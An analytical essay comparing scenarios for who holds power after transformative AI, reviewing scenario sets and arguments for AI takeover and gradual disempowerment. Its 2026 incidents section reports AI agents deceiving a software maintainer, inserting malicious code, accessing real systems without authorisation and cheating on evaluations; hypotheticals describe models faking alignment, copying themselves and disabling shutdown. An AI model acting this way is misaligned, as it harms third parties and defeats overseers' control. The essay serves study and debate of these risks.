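# Who would hold power after transformative AI: the main scenarios compared

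## Why advanced AI could change who holds power

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be AI that could take over most of the work of human scientists and engineers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, the paper describes the years after 1925 as if events had happened ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

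A change that large would probably also shift power, meaning who gets to decide and whom others have to obey. Writers on the subject disagree about whether power would go to AI systems, to a dictator or a single company, or to no one in particular. Most of their views, though, rest on the observation that rulers currently need the labour of the people they rule, and that those people can withhold it.

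### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers and police carry out their orders, officials run the administration, workers produce the goods, and taxpayers fund all of it. This dependence alone spreads some power through society, whatever the constitution says. It is the starting point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people could use AI to take over a state.

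*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They can act explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have implicit influence, which may matter more. A state that needs a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to look after both, even if nobody votes. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. It also cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. The economy also depends on people. Around 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending, which people can afford mainly because they work, makes up about 70% of output.

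Reliance on human soldiers limits a government in two ways. It cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits from, because its soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and whole units can also disobey orders.

None of this guarantees decent government. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that regimes have found many people willing to commit murder and genocide. But they argue that these regimes still depended on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse.

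The nearest thing to a test comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings, claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which both spend heavily on their citizens. Norway, a stable democracy well before it found oil, shares the proceeds widely. So resource income seems to make governments less dependent on their people without determining how those governments treat them. Every rentier state still needs human soldiers and officials, so the comparison covers only part of what AI might change.

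### What happens when AI does the work

Soldiers are the clearest case. A ruler with drones and robots that follow orders doesn't have to worry about whether conscripts will fire on a crowd. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most humans are willing to be. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Seizing power may not require full automation of the military. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

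Officials restrain a government by interpreting rules, asking questions and sometimes resigning. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and has them prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal checks that an order is legal. When officials resign in protest, the president continues because the AI systems can do the officials' work.

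Workers have leverage because production stops when they do. AI that could replace them would end that leverage, including for manual workers if robots become good and cheap enough. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If it no longer did, the owners of AI might in effect control policy through wealth alone. Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, which came to about 2% of US output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei estimated that the richest person alive already had roughly $700 billion.

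Under present tax rules, governments might run short of money before AI frees them from depending on their citizens for revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. If public services grow with demand, further automation of the public sector adds to the strain on budgets in all but two member states. If foreigners own the new machines, much of the income escapes tax altogether. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem. The usual argument that a state which taxes AI profits will behave like one which sells oil fits a later stage, when states have learned to tax AI or own it outright.

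People with no other leverage over a state can revolt as a last resort, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let the state predict unrest and stop it before it builds any pressure.

How much of this follows depends on whom the AI systems obey. Like people, they could refuse illegal orders if their makers trained them to, and Forethought expects real pressure to build military and government systems that put the law first. But it worries that officials in a hurry might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. Even a well-designed system would change how this check on power works, because refusal would depend on whoever writes and enforces the training rules instead of on thousands of people who each decide for themselves.

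Rulers would have reasons to automate even if they didn't want to take away anyone's freedom. A country that kept humans in every military and administrative role could fall behind one that didn't, and AI administrators would be cheaper and faster. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure could remove human influence step by step, without a coup, and possibly leave no human in charge. Forethought is more concerned that a few people will see an opportunity to seize power and use it. Both accounts are partly extrapolation, since no one has observed a state that didn't need people to run it.

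### From replacing people to overpowering rivals

The argument so far holds even if AI only matches human workers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Amodei describes something close to it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Forethought imagines a leading project running millions of such systems in parallel.

Whoever built a superintelligence might not control it, because it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a model might behave well in training only to get released, then later copy itself and disable the systems meant to shut it down.

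An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. If a company's models design and train successors that are better at the same job, a modest lead over rivals could widen quickly.

People are discussing this question now largely because a few firms lead the field and AI does a growing share of their research. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let companies build AI into their own software. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did the rating, and humans had some involvement in all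 the measured work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the company's progress had sped up markedly. Governments have their own reason to pay attention. Amodei has argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a cybersecurity risk AI could pose, proves that AI models are now strategically important tools for nations.

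A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all others combined. If one country's military had the "country of geniuses" and no other country had anything similar, Amodei thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. The holder could then create a singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level. A world government set up by treaty would also be a singleton, so the term doesn't imply tyranny. In a multipolar world, there are several independent powers, none of which can dominate the rest. Such a world may not be free either. Amodei gives the example of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which rival blocs hold each other off while each represses its own population.

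Two further ideas explain why some writers think these outcomes would differ from past shifts in power between states. The first is cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that an advanced civilization could reach and use. The Sun, for instance, emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a country or company that got to this energy first could outgrow everyone else without using force. The second is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce from that copy, so that the workforce never aged or became less loyal.

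### Five paths

A path, here, is a course of events that settles who holds power. Most of the published scenarios follow one of five, or some mixture of them:

- AI takeover is the path on which AI systems with goals people did not intend come to hold decisive power.
- Seizure by a small group is the path on which a few people, one company or one state use AI to gain control over everyone else.
- Open competition is the path on which several powers with advanced AI keep competing and none plans the outcome.
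- Negotiated settlement is the path on which rival powers agree on limits or on a division of power and resources.
- Extended deliberation is the path on which society puts off permanent choices while it works out what it should want.

Who holds power, how they came to hold it, and what they do with it are separate questions, though discussions of these paths often conflate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two routes to a world government. A country or coalition might become so much stronger than the rest of the world that it governs by default, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage the technology and avoid a race. The two governments could look alike even though one gained power through superior force and the other through consent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process of mostly open competition that might end with AI systems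 holding power. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a project controlling superintelligence might hand power back to others, for example by releasing its models to the public, but nobody outside the project could compel it to do so.

Calling a path likely is also different from calling it desirable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that there are reasonable arguments for AI takeover as the default outcome without a concerted effort to prevent it, and says so to encourage that effort. *How to Make the Future Better* says the option of a joint AI project that includes China is worth having, but calls such a project extremely infeasible in the political climate of 2025.

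The two judgements do affect each other when people give advice. In January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He therefore recommended in his essay that democracies restrict chip sales to China and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, a policy that would also benefit Anthropic. By September, as Anthropic noted, he was calling for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development. A person can change a recommendation that much without changing their values if they come to think an agreement has become possible.

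## Published sets of scenarios and how they can be ranked

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures with advanced AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, one of the first long lists of this kind. In one, a benevolent AI runs society. In another, people keep a superintelligence locked up and live off what it invents, and in a third, a surveillance state bans the research so that nobody builds one. Tegmark compares the twelve by asking whether superintelligence exists and whether humans survive, stay in control and live happily. Those questions cover the end states but not how people got there, which researchers try to explain in most of the lists they have published since 2025.

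### Scenarios for policymakers

In July 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Its scenarios combine two levels of centralization in AGI development with four outcomes. Either several actors race closely or one leads, and in each case AGI might strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or its development might stop.

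When several actors race, the best outcome for the United States is a coalition of democracies that stays ahead by denying chips to its rivals. In "Cold War 2", the US and China reach rough parity and automate their militaries. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and states lose power to them. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident leads to a treaty that limits development.

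If one actor leads, the US might dominate as it did in the 1990s, or China might gain the advantage because AGI suits authoritarian rule. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems coordinate with one another and become too essential to turn off. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears falling behind permanently and risks war over Taiwan.

The researchers drafted a set of scenarios from the existing literature, tested it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, and revised it into the final eight. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, so inclusion in the set doesn't imply that all eight are equally likely. They also acknowledge that they mainly interviewed AI experts, whose blind spots may have affected the scenarios.

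The grid sorts countries better than it sorts power. "Cold War 2" is in the column where America's adversaries gain because China rises from where it started, although the story ends in parity. "The Corked Bottle" counts as a halt even though both governments secretly carry on. "The AGI Coup" is in the row where one actor leads, but it begins with companies and states racing to deploy AGI while the cautious ones fall behind. Among the five paths, it is an AI takeover that grows out of open competition.

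The grid also has no cell for a few people using AI to take over the United States itself. The 1990s scenario puts AGI under the government's direct control and assumes that policymakers find ways to govern it properly. A president who replaced protesting officials with AI, as in Forethought's scenario, would still count as an American success on this grid.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set of scenarios more mechanically. By its own account, its staff listed 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, a developer is a "clear front-runner" if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast.

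Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The staff threw out those they thought contradictory, implausible or unhelpful, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They revised these over several months using comments from 20 experts, none from the AI industry.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI progress stalls; in "Big AI", a handful of American firms dominate; in "Diplomacy", a frightening incident brings governments together; in "Arms Race", the US and China build secret state projects; and in "Take-off", there is an intelligence explosion. A chart places the five by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. "Plateau" has aged worst, because progress in it levels off by late 2026, when AI was actually doing a growing share of the leading companies' research.

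The staff removed combinations in which powerful open models (which anyone can download and modify) cause no large-scale misuse. They say they did this because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because such an outcome is unlikely. The number of endings that feature a disaster with open models therefore reflects an editorial choice, not how likely such a disaster is. The Centre assigned no likelihoods to any of the scenarios.

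It also cut decisive strategic advantage from the list of core factors, on the grounds that superintelligence would probably bring such an advantage anyway. This sensibly avoids double counting, but it removes the factor most directly about who ends up with power.

The paired endings show that speed and concentration alone do little to determine how a scenario turns out. "Take-off" has two endings that start from the same point on the chart. In one, self-improving AI brings abundance and machines help to govern. In the other, the AI systems turn out to have only pretended to serve people while pursuing other goals.

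"Diplomacy" explains more about how one path turns into another. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams, before its developer and the US military shut it down. Public alarm eventually helps produce a US-China deal not to release more capable models, which can lead to a lasting settlement or only pause the competition. In the better ending, researchers learn to detect when an AI is deceiving them, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses AI companies, taxes them at 25% and lets members raise the capability limit by a supermajority. In the worse ending, safety research lags. The US then approves a twelve-month pilot of the restricted systems, China does the same within days, and both sides treat the pilots as a race.

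### Beliefs, stories and plans

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, classifies experts' beliefs rather than possible outcomes. It identifies three schools of thought in their public statements. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human jobs, but states and markets survive in recognisable form.

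This scheme is useful because it shows where the disagreements lie. People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree that superintelligence could come within years, and that AI research done by AI could speed up progress enormously. They disagree about whether the builders will know how to control what they build. People who hold the replacement doctrine reject the earlier premise that AI will be powerful enough to overturn the existing order. Many experts hedge between these positions. Amodei, for example, worried about both dominance and loss of control.

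But the three doctrines don't cover every combination of these beliefs. Under the dominance doctrine, superintelligence that its owners can control produces one winner. Yet several powers might build it at nearly the same time, with none able to disarm the others, and none of the three doctrines describes that open competition. The four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A list on which superintelligence leads either to one power's supremacy or to catastrophe makes the case for not building it look stronger than a fuller list would.

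AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells one detailed story with two alternative endings. A fictional American company builds a series of AI agents, each helping to build the next, until its staff find signs that the latest one, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which shapes its successor to suit itself, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to safer models whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence.

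A story like this, unlike a grid, has to explain how each event leads to the next. But readers may assume that its two endings are the only options. One is an AI takeover, and the other at least comes close to a small group holding power. Neither ending describes a world where many people decide.

The people behind these schemes also have ties to one another, so the schemes' agreement should not be treated as independent. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, along with Jeff Alstott of RAND and Tom Davidson of Forethought. Pavel and colleagues thank Alstott for his support and cite AI 2027. If all the schemes missed the same possibility, it might be because the same few dozen people talk to one another.

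In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on the risk of AI takeover, orders possible responses to that risk by how much political will they need, which also determines how much time there is for safety work. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months making its AI safe. Under Plan D, most of the company isn't interested, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort.

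Greenblatt thinks the risk of AI takeover rises steeply from Plan A to Plan E, but recommends that people work mainly on C and D. That makes sense if A and B depend on political support that few safety researchers can create. He ranks the plans only by misalignment risk. If they worked, Plan B would give the US government obedient AI and a lead of a year or more, while Plan C would give a company the same with a smaller lead. Someone who fears dictators more than rogue AI might rank the plans differently.

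Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher have compared strategies by what would have to go right for each. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they consider four scenarios and favour "Off Switch and Halt" because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Counting conditions is only a rough guide, because a plan with one nearly impossible requirement is worse than a plan with five easy ones. Getting rival governments to stop together might be nearly impossible.

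Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more interested in how the remedies conflict. His July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory, places them on a spectrum from control to distribution. Control means measures such as limiting the best models to governments and trusted users. Distribution means giving many people access and making governments and AI companies more transparent. Restricting models could stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon, but it could also leave a few officials and executives with abilities nobody else has.

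Barak's position on the scale varies with the risk. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so he considers giving defenders good tools at least as important as blocking attackers. He is less sure which side AI would help with biological weapons, and sees models that refuse to help as a way to allow time for better defences. How much control is desirable therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether attack or defence is easier.

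His list of bad outcomes includes misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a shift in the global balance of power towards authoritarian countries. It also includes the "hot mess", where many smaller failures add up and no single one is to blame. He guesses that if things went wrong, it would be in this way. Every scheme here could miss such an outcome, because neat categories tend to leave out mixtures. But a category for everything else is hard to test or plan for.

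### Maps of good outcomes

All the schemes so far mostly deal with dangers. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the same forum, collects hopeful proposals and groups them into five overlapping clusters:

- AI makes people so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
- Groups with different values live side by side, and anyone can leave a society they don't like.
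- People put off permanent choices about values until they understand more.
- Humanity makes a deal with more powerful AI systems and keeps a limited share of the universe.
- AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and helps to bring it about.

The post treats these as ingredients that people could combine. It also separates visions that name a destination, such as a deal over shares of the universe, from those that describe a process for finding one. A society that people can freely leave is a process because it doesn't settle how anyone will live.

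Its main criticism is that most of these visions describe a stable world but not the transition to it, when AI is advancing quickly and the institutions for handling it don't exist yet. Rivals who expected a permanent settlement might rush to grab what they could before it took effect. RAND's grid has the opposite problem, because it covers the struggle more fully than the question of what anyone should want from it.

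The clusters only partly overlap with the five paths. The cluster about postponing permanent choices is close to extended deliberation. The cluster about a deal with AI systems sounds like a negotiated settlement, but the deal is between humanity and its more powerful successors, not between rival human powers. According to the post, "negotiation" may not be the right word if the stronger side can simply make an offer and wait.

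### Two scales for comparing the paths

None of these schemes sorts futures by how hard people fight over power or by how much they choose the outcome. Greenblatt's comes closest to the second, since people need political will to make any choice together. The two scales below are for comparing the five paths, and the ratings are judgements.

Power is contested when rivals with incompatible aims are trying to take it from one another. A path rates high if they try hard and keep trying. This matters because such rivals have reasons to cut corners on safety, sabotage each other or strike first. The rating is separate from the number of powers. In RAND's war scenario, one country clearly leads in AI, but power is highly contested because China can't accept that lead. Power would be less contested between two countries that inspected each other's data centres and kept to agreed limits, although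 neither would dominate.

Deliberateness is how far an outcome results from considered choice by the people it affects, rather than from pressure or accident. A path rates high only if many of those people have a say in the outcome and enough time and freedom to consider saying no. A carefully planned coup does not rate high, because hardly anyone takes part in the planning. A referendum held while a foreign army waits at the border does not rate high either, even if turnout is high, because voters are not free to say no.

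| Path | Contested power | Deliberateness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Anywhere from low to high | Lowest | AI systems might use force, or people might hand over authority bit by bit. Either way, nobody meant to give power to systems with those goals. |
| Seizure by a small group | High during the seizure, low afterwards | Very low | The group has to beat or outwit everyone who could stop it. It chooses the outcome, and everyone else has to live with it. |
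| Open competition | High for as long as it lasts | Low | Each power keeps trying to gain on the others. Leaders and voters choose their own country's moves, but nobody chooses the combined result. |
| Negotiated settlement | Medium | Medium to high | Rivals still want different things but accept limits on how they pursue them. Negotiators choose the terms, perhaps without consulting people they don't represent. |
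| Extended deliberation | Low, if the interim rules hold | Highest | People agree not to settle the biggest questions yet, and use the time to think and argue about them. |

The ratings for seizure and open competition on deliberateness are the hardest to defend. Open competition rates higher because the scale counts choice by the people affected. Under open competition, at least some of them can vote, change jobs, move abroad or lobby for a treaty, and a successful seizure takes most of those options away. One could argue that a coup is more deliberate because someone plans it, while nobody plans the outcome of competition. If every competing state were a dictatorship, there would be little difference between the two scenarios.

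The low rating for contest under extended deliberation also depends on the assumption that some enforcer stops rivals from taking what they want while everyone waits. If the enforcer is weak, deliberation turns back into competition, and an enforcer that is too strong may take power itself.

Both scales can be high at once. Elections are contested, since parties with incompatible aims compete for office, but they can also be highly deliberate, because voters have considered the candidates and accepted the rules. So a high rating for contest isn't bad in itself. A contest is dangerous when the losers could lose everything or the winner can prevent any future contest.

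### Hard cases

Contested power is low in a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself secure, because nobody can challenge it. It is also low under extended deliberation, so the two would seem alike if judged only by how peaceful the world was. But in the dictatorship, a few people chose the outcome and everybody else had no say. The same dictatorship would have rated high for contest in the week of the coup, which is why the table gives seizure two ratings.

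Gradual loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues warn of, is also peaceful and needs no plot. It scores very close to the stable dictatorship on the two scales because it is uncontested and hardly chosen by the people it affects. But the two call for different prevention. Stopping a coup means finding and blocking the people who plan it, while gradual loss of control may involve nobody to block, so preventing it means changing the incentives that make each step attractive. When deliberateness is low, it therefore helps to ask whether a few people chose the outcome or nobody did.

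Companies could also gain power without seizing it. In one ending of "Big AI", Özcan and colleagues imagine a handful of firms whose services are so essential that withdrawing them would cripple the economy. Politicians know this and avoid crossing the firms. Most customers like the products and accept the trade-off, but in choosing a product they did not choose who should influence the government. This case falls between seizure and open competition, and would move towards seizure if the firms deliberately threatened to withdraw their services.

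Treaties can be less deliberate than they look. Amadori and colleagues note that some supporters of the dominance doctrine want a coalition of democracies to win the AI race and then press other countries to accept limits on the technology. Those countries would have little freedom to refuse to sign. On the scales, such a treaty would be closer to a seizure of power by the coalition than to a settlement between equals, even if its terms were generous.

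In the "Multipolar World" ending of "Arms Race", the US and China distrust each other and keep having crises. After each one, they reluctantly give an international monitoring group a little more authority. The EU, now central to the monitoring, argues that it needs its own advanced AI for this work, and the world settles into three blocs that watch one another. This arrangement includes the inspections of a negotiated settlement, but nobody set out to create it and much of it developed without a plan. It therefore deserves a lower rating for deliberateness than a treaty with the same content that governments had debated and approved.

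AI 2027 shows most clearly that neither scale measures how good an outcome is. Nearly everyone dies in one ending, while people prosper in the other, the slowdown ending. That difference matters more than anything in the table, but both endings follow from a decision by a few people inside one company and one government, and both rate near the bottom for deliberateness. Someone could reasonably prefer the slowdown ending to a long and fair public debate that led to a terrible mistake.

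## The view that AI systems will end up holding power

The general argument for AI takeover has four premises: AI systems become more capable than people, some of them have goals nobody intended, power helps with almost any goal, and people can't take power back once they have lost it. The argument doesn't depend on the details of any one story, such as the "race" ending of AI 2027. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Joe Carlsmith have defended versions of it at length.

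### The argument for takeover

AI already beats the best humans at many games and at predicting the structure of proteins. An intelligence explosion, or profits from AI that fund more research, could widen the gap. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025) that diminishing returns could limit both. But a takeover might not require an intelligence explosion. Companies can run many copies of a system, so AI systems could outnumber people as well as outperform them. People have already begun using AI to trade stocks and operate military drones.

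Companies want AI that pursues goals, because customers can then ask for a result without spelling out the steps. But it is difficult to make sure that a system has the goal its developers intended. Developers reward good behaviour in training, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A customer service system that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings will act alike until there is a way to get high ratings without helping anyone. Nobody has a reliable method for telling such systems apart in advance, and the argument holds even if only some of them have the wrong goal.

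According to the instrumental convergence thesis, AI systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and staying switched on are as useful to a system that looks for cures as to one that sells insurance. Systems would have reason to pursue these things even without malice or a wish to rule. Because more money is usually more useful, a system might never reach a point where it has enough.

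People might not be able to switch off a misaligned AI system as they would a faulty machine. By the time a takeover became possible, they might have put AI systems in charge of factories, weapons and power grids, and those systems might be better than people at predicting what people would do next. There might also be little warning, because a misaligned system might behave well until people could no longer stop it. People would have to catch every dangerous system in time, because one successful takeover would be enough for AI systems to gain power.

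Experts disagree about how seriously to take this possibility. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are worried, while Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

### How AI systems misbehaved in 2026

Until recently, there was little real-world evidence of what capable AI systems would do to reach a goal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive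 one of its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent's task was to solve a security challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing that task. This looks like a small-scale case of instrumental convergence, in which the agent sought someone's trust because it would help with the task. One agent also offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused what it had left behind. This matters because a takeover by many AI systems would require them to cooperate.

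The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task legitimately, but in some runs it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI couldn't yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

The same uncertainty appears in Anthropic's (2026) assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet connection, but a setup error had left one open. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to this error and the models' belief that everything was simulated. After a closer look, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence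 that the targets were real. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model hardly changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It was judging its own product, though it agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Its assessment also doesn't cover the AISI incident. OpenAI has had the problem too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an OpenAI disclosure that its models broke into a real website because the site had the same name as a fictional company in a test.

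Newer models don't consistently behave better. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

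These incidents are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably stop capable systems from doing harm when harm helps with a task. They are much weaker evidence that any system seeks lasting power, since the agents were working on challenges that people had set them. People also regained control easily. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and more capable systems might do much more in that time.

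### From AI gaining power to people losing it

Even if all four premises are true, they aren't enough to show that people would lose power. Bales points out that "power" can mean either the ability to get things done or control over somebody else. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains the ability to do many things, and so do the patients. But with control over others, at least when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. The claim that power helps with almost any goal is about the ability to get things done, so it doesn't follow that AI systems would control anyone.

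Bales distinguishes three ways in which people might nevertheless lose out:

- Domination: AI systems exercise illegitimate control over people.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization.

AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales finds this argument vulnerable because it requires AI of just the right strength. Weak systems couldn't overpower people, while very strong ones would gain little from human labour and face little threat from human resistance. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" in between, where control is both possible and worthwhile, but Bales isn't sure it exists. If AI progress is gradual, systems might pass through the zone, perhaps only briefly.

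Even within the zone, AI systems might do better by trading than by using force. People would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and might ally with some AI systems against others. They might also bargain with AI systems before any fighting started. This is less reassuring about later years than about early ones, because people whose labour had become worthless could trade only what they owned, and only if AI systems respected their ownership.

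AI systems could also harm people without controlling them, by taking resources that people need. This could happen even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to the systems. The risk depends mostly on how broad the systems' goals are. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more land and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers most worried about takeover, points out that an AI could even use the atoms in human bodies for something else.

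Bales thinks the case for the most extreme outcomes is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and have unbounded goals, but regards the arguments that this will happen as speculative. Companies have reason to build systems that pursue open-ended aims for months at a time, since running a business requires it. But running a business doesn't require unlimited ambition, and Anthropic found no sign of such ambition in the incidents it examined. Even systems with narrow goals could together leave people without enough resources if many of them each took a little.

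### Survival with a small share

AI systems could take nearly everything and still leave people alone. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. People might live well but would have no say in most of what happened. AI systems might allow this because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that made Earth not worth seizing.

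*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 forum post, presents AI systems holding power over a surviving humanity as a likely outcome if the current course of AI development soon leads to AGI. The argument is mainly that a superintelligence could keep humanity alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources, since about four billion galaxies are within reach. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to people, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and therefore no such reason to treat them badly. It would need only a little concern for people to keep them alive, and it might pick that up from training on human writing. Similarly, people probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources.

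One commenter objects that this outcome requires AI systems to care about people within a narrow range. If they cared slightly less, humanity would die out, and if they cared slightly more, they might give people a real share of power. Another borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky about a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors built around the Sun. If its builders left a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth, they would give up about the same fraction of their wealth as a billionaire giving away a few dollars, yet billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them.

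A third commenter replies that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. That fraction seems sufficient, but people have still let many species die out, and an animal in a reserve doesn't choose the terms on which it survives. The way to preserve humanity with the fewest resources might not save anyone now alive. The discussion under the post includes the possibility that a superintelligence trying to use as little as possible lets everyone die and recreates humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

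The post argues that even the comfortable version would be an enormous loss, because humanity would permanently give up almost all cosmic resources. It says humanity could keep far more by delaying superintelligence, even for a thousand years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept the smaller share, especially if it came with much longer lives.

### Losing control without a takeover

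In what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, humans lose control as companies, governments and cultures stop depending on people and slowly stop serving them. Unlike a sudden takeover, this can happen without an adversary or a single moment when people lose.

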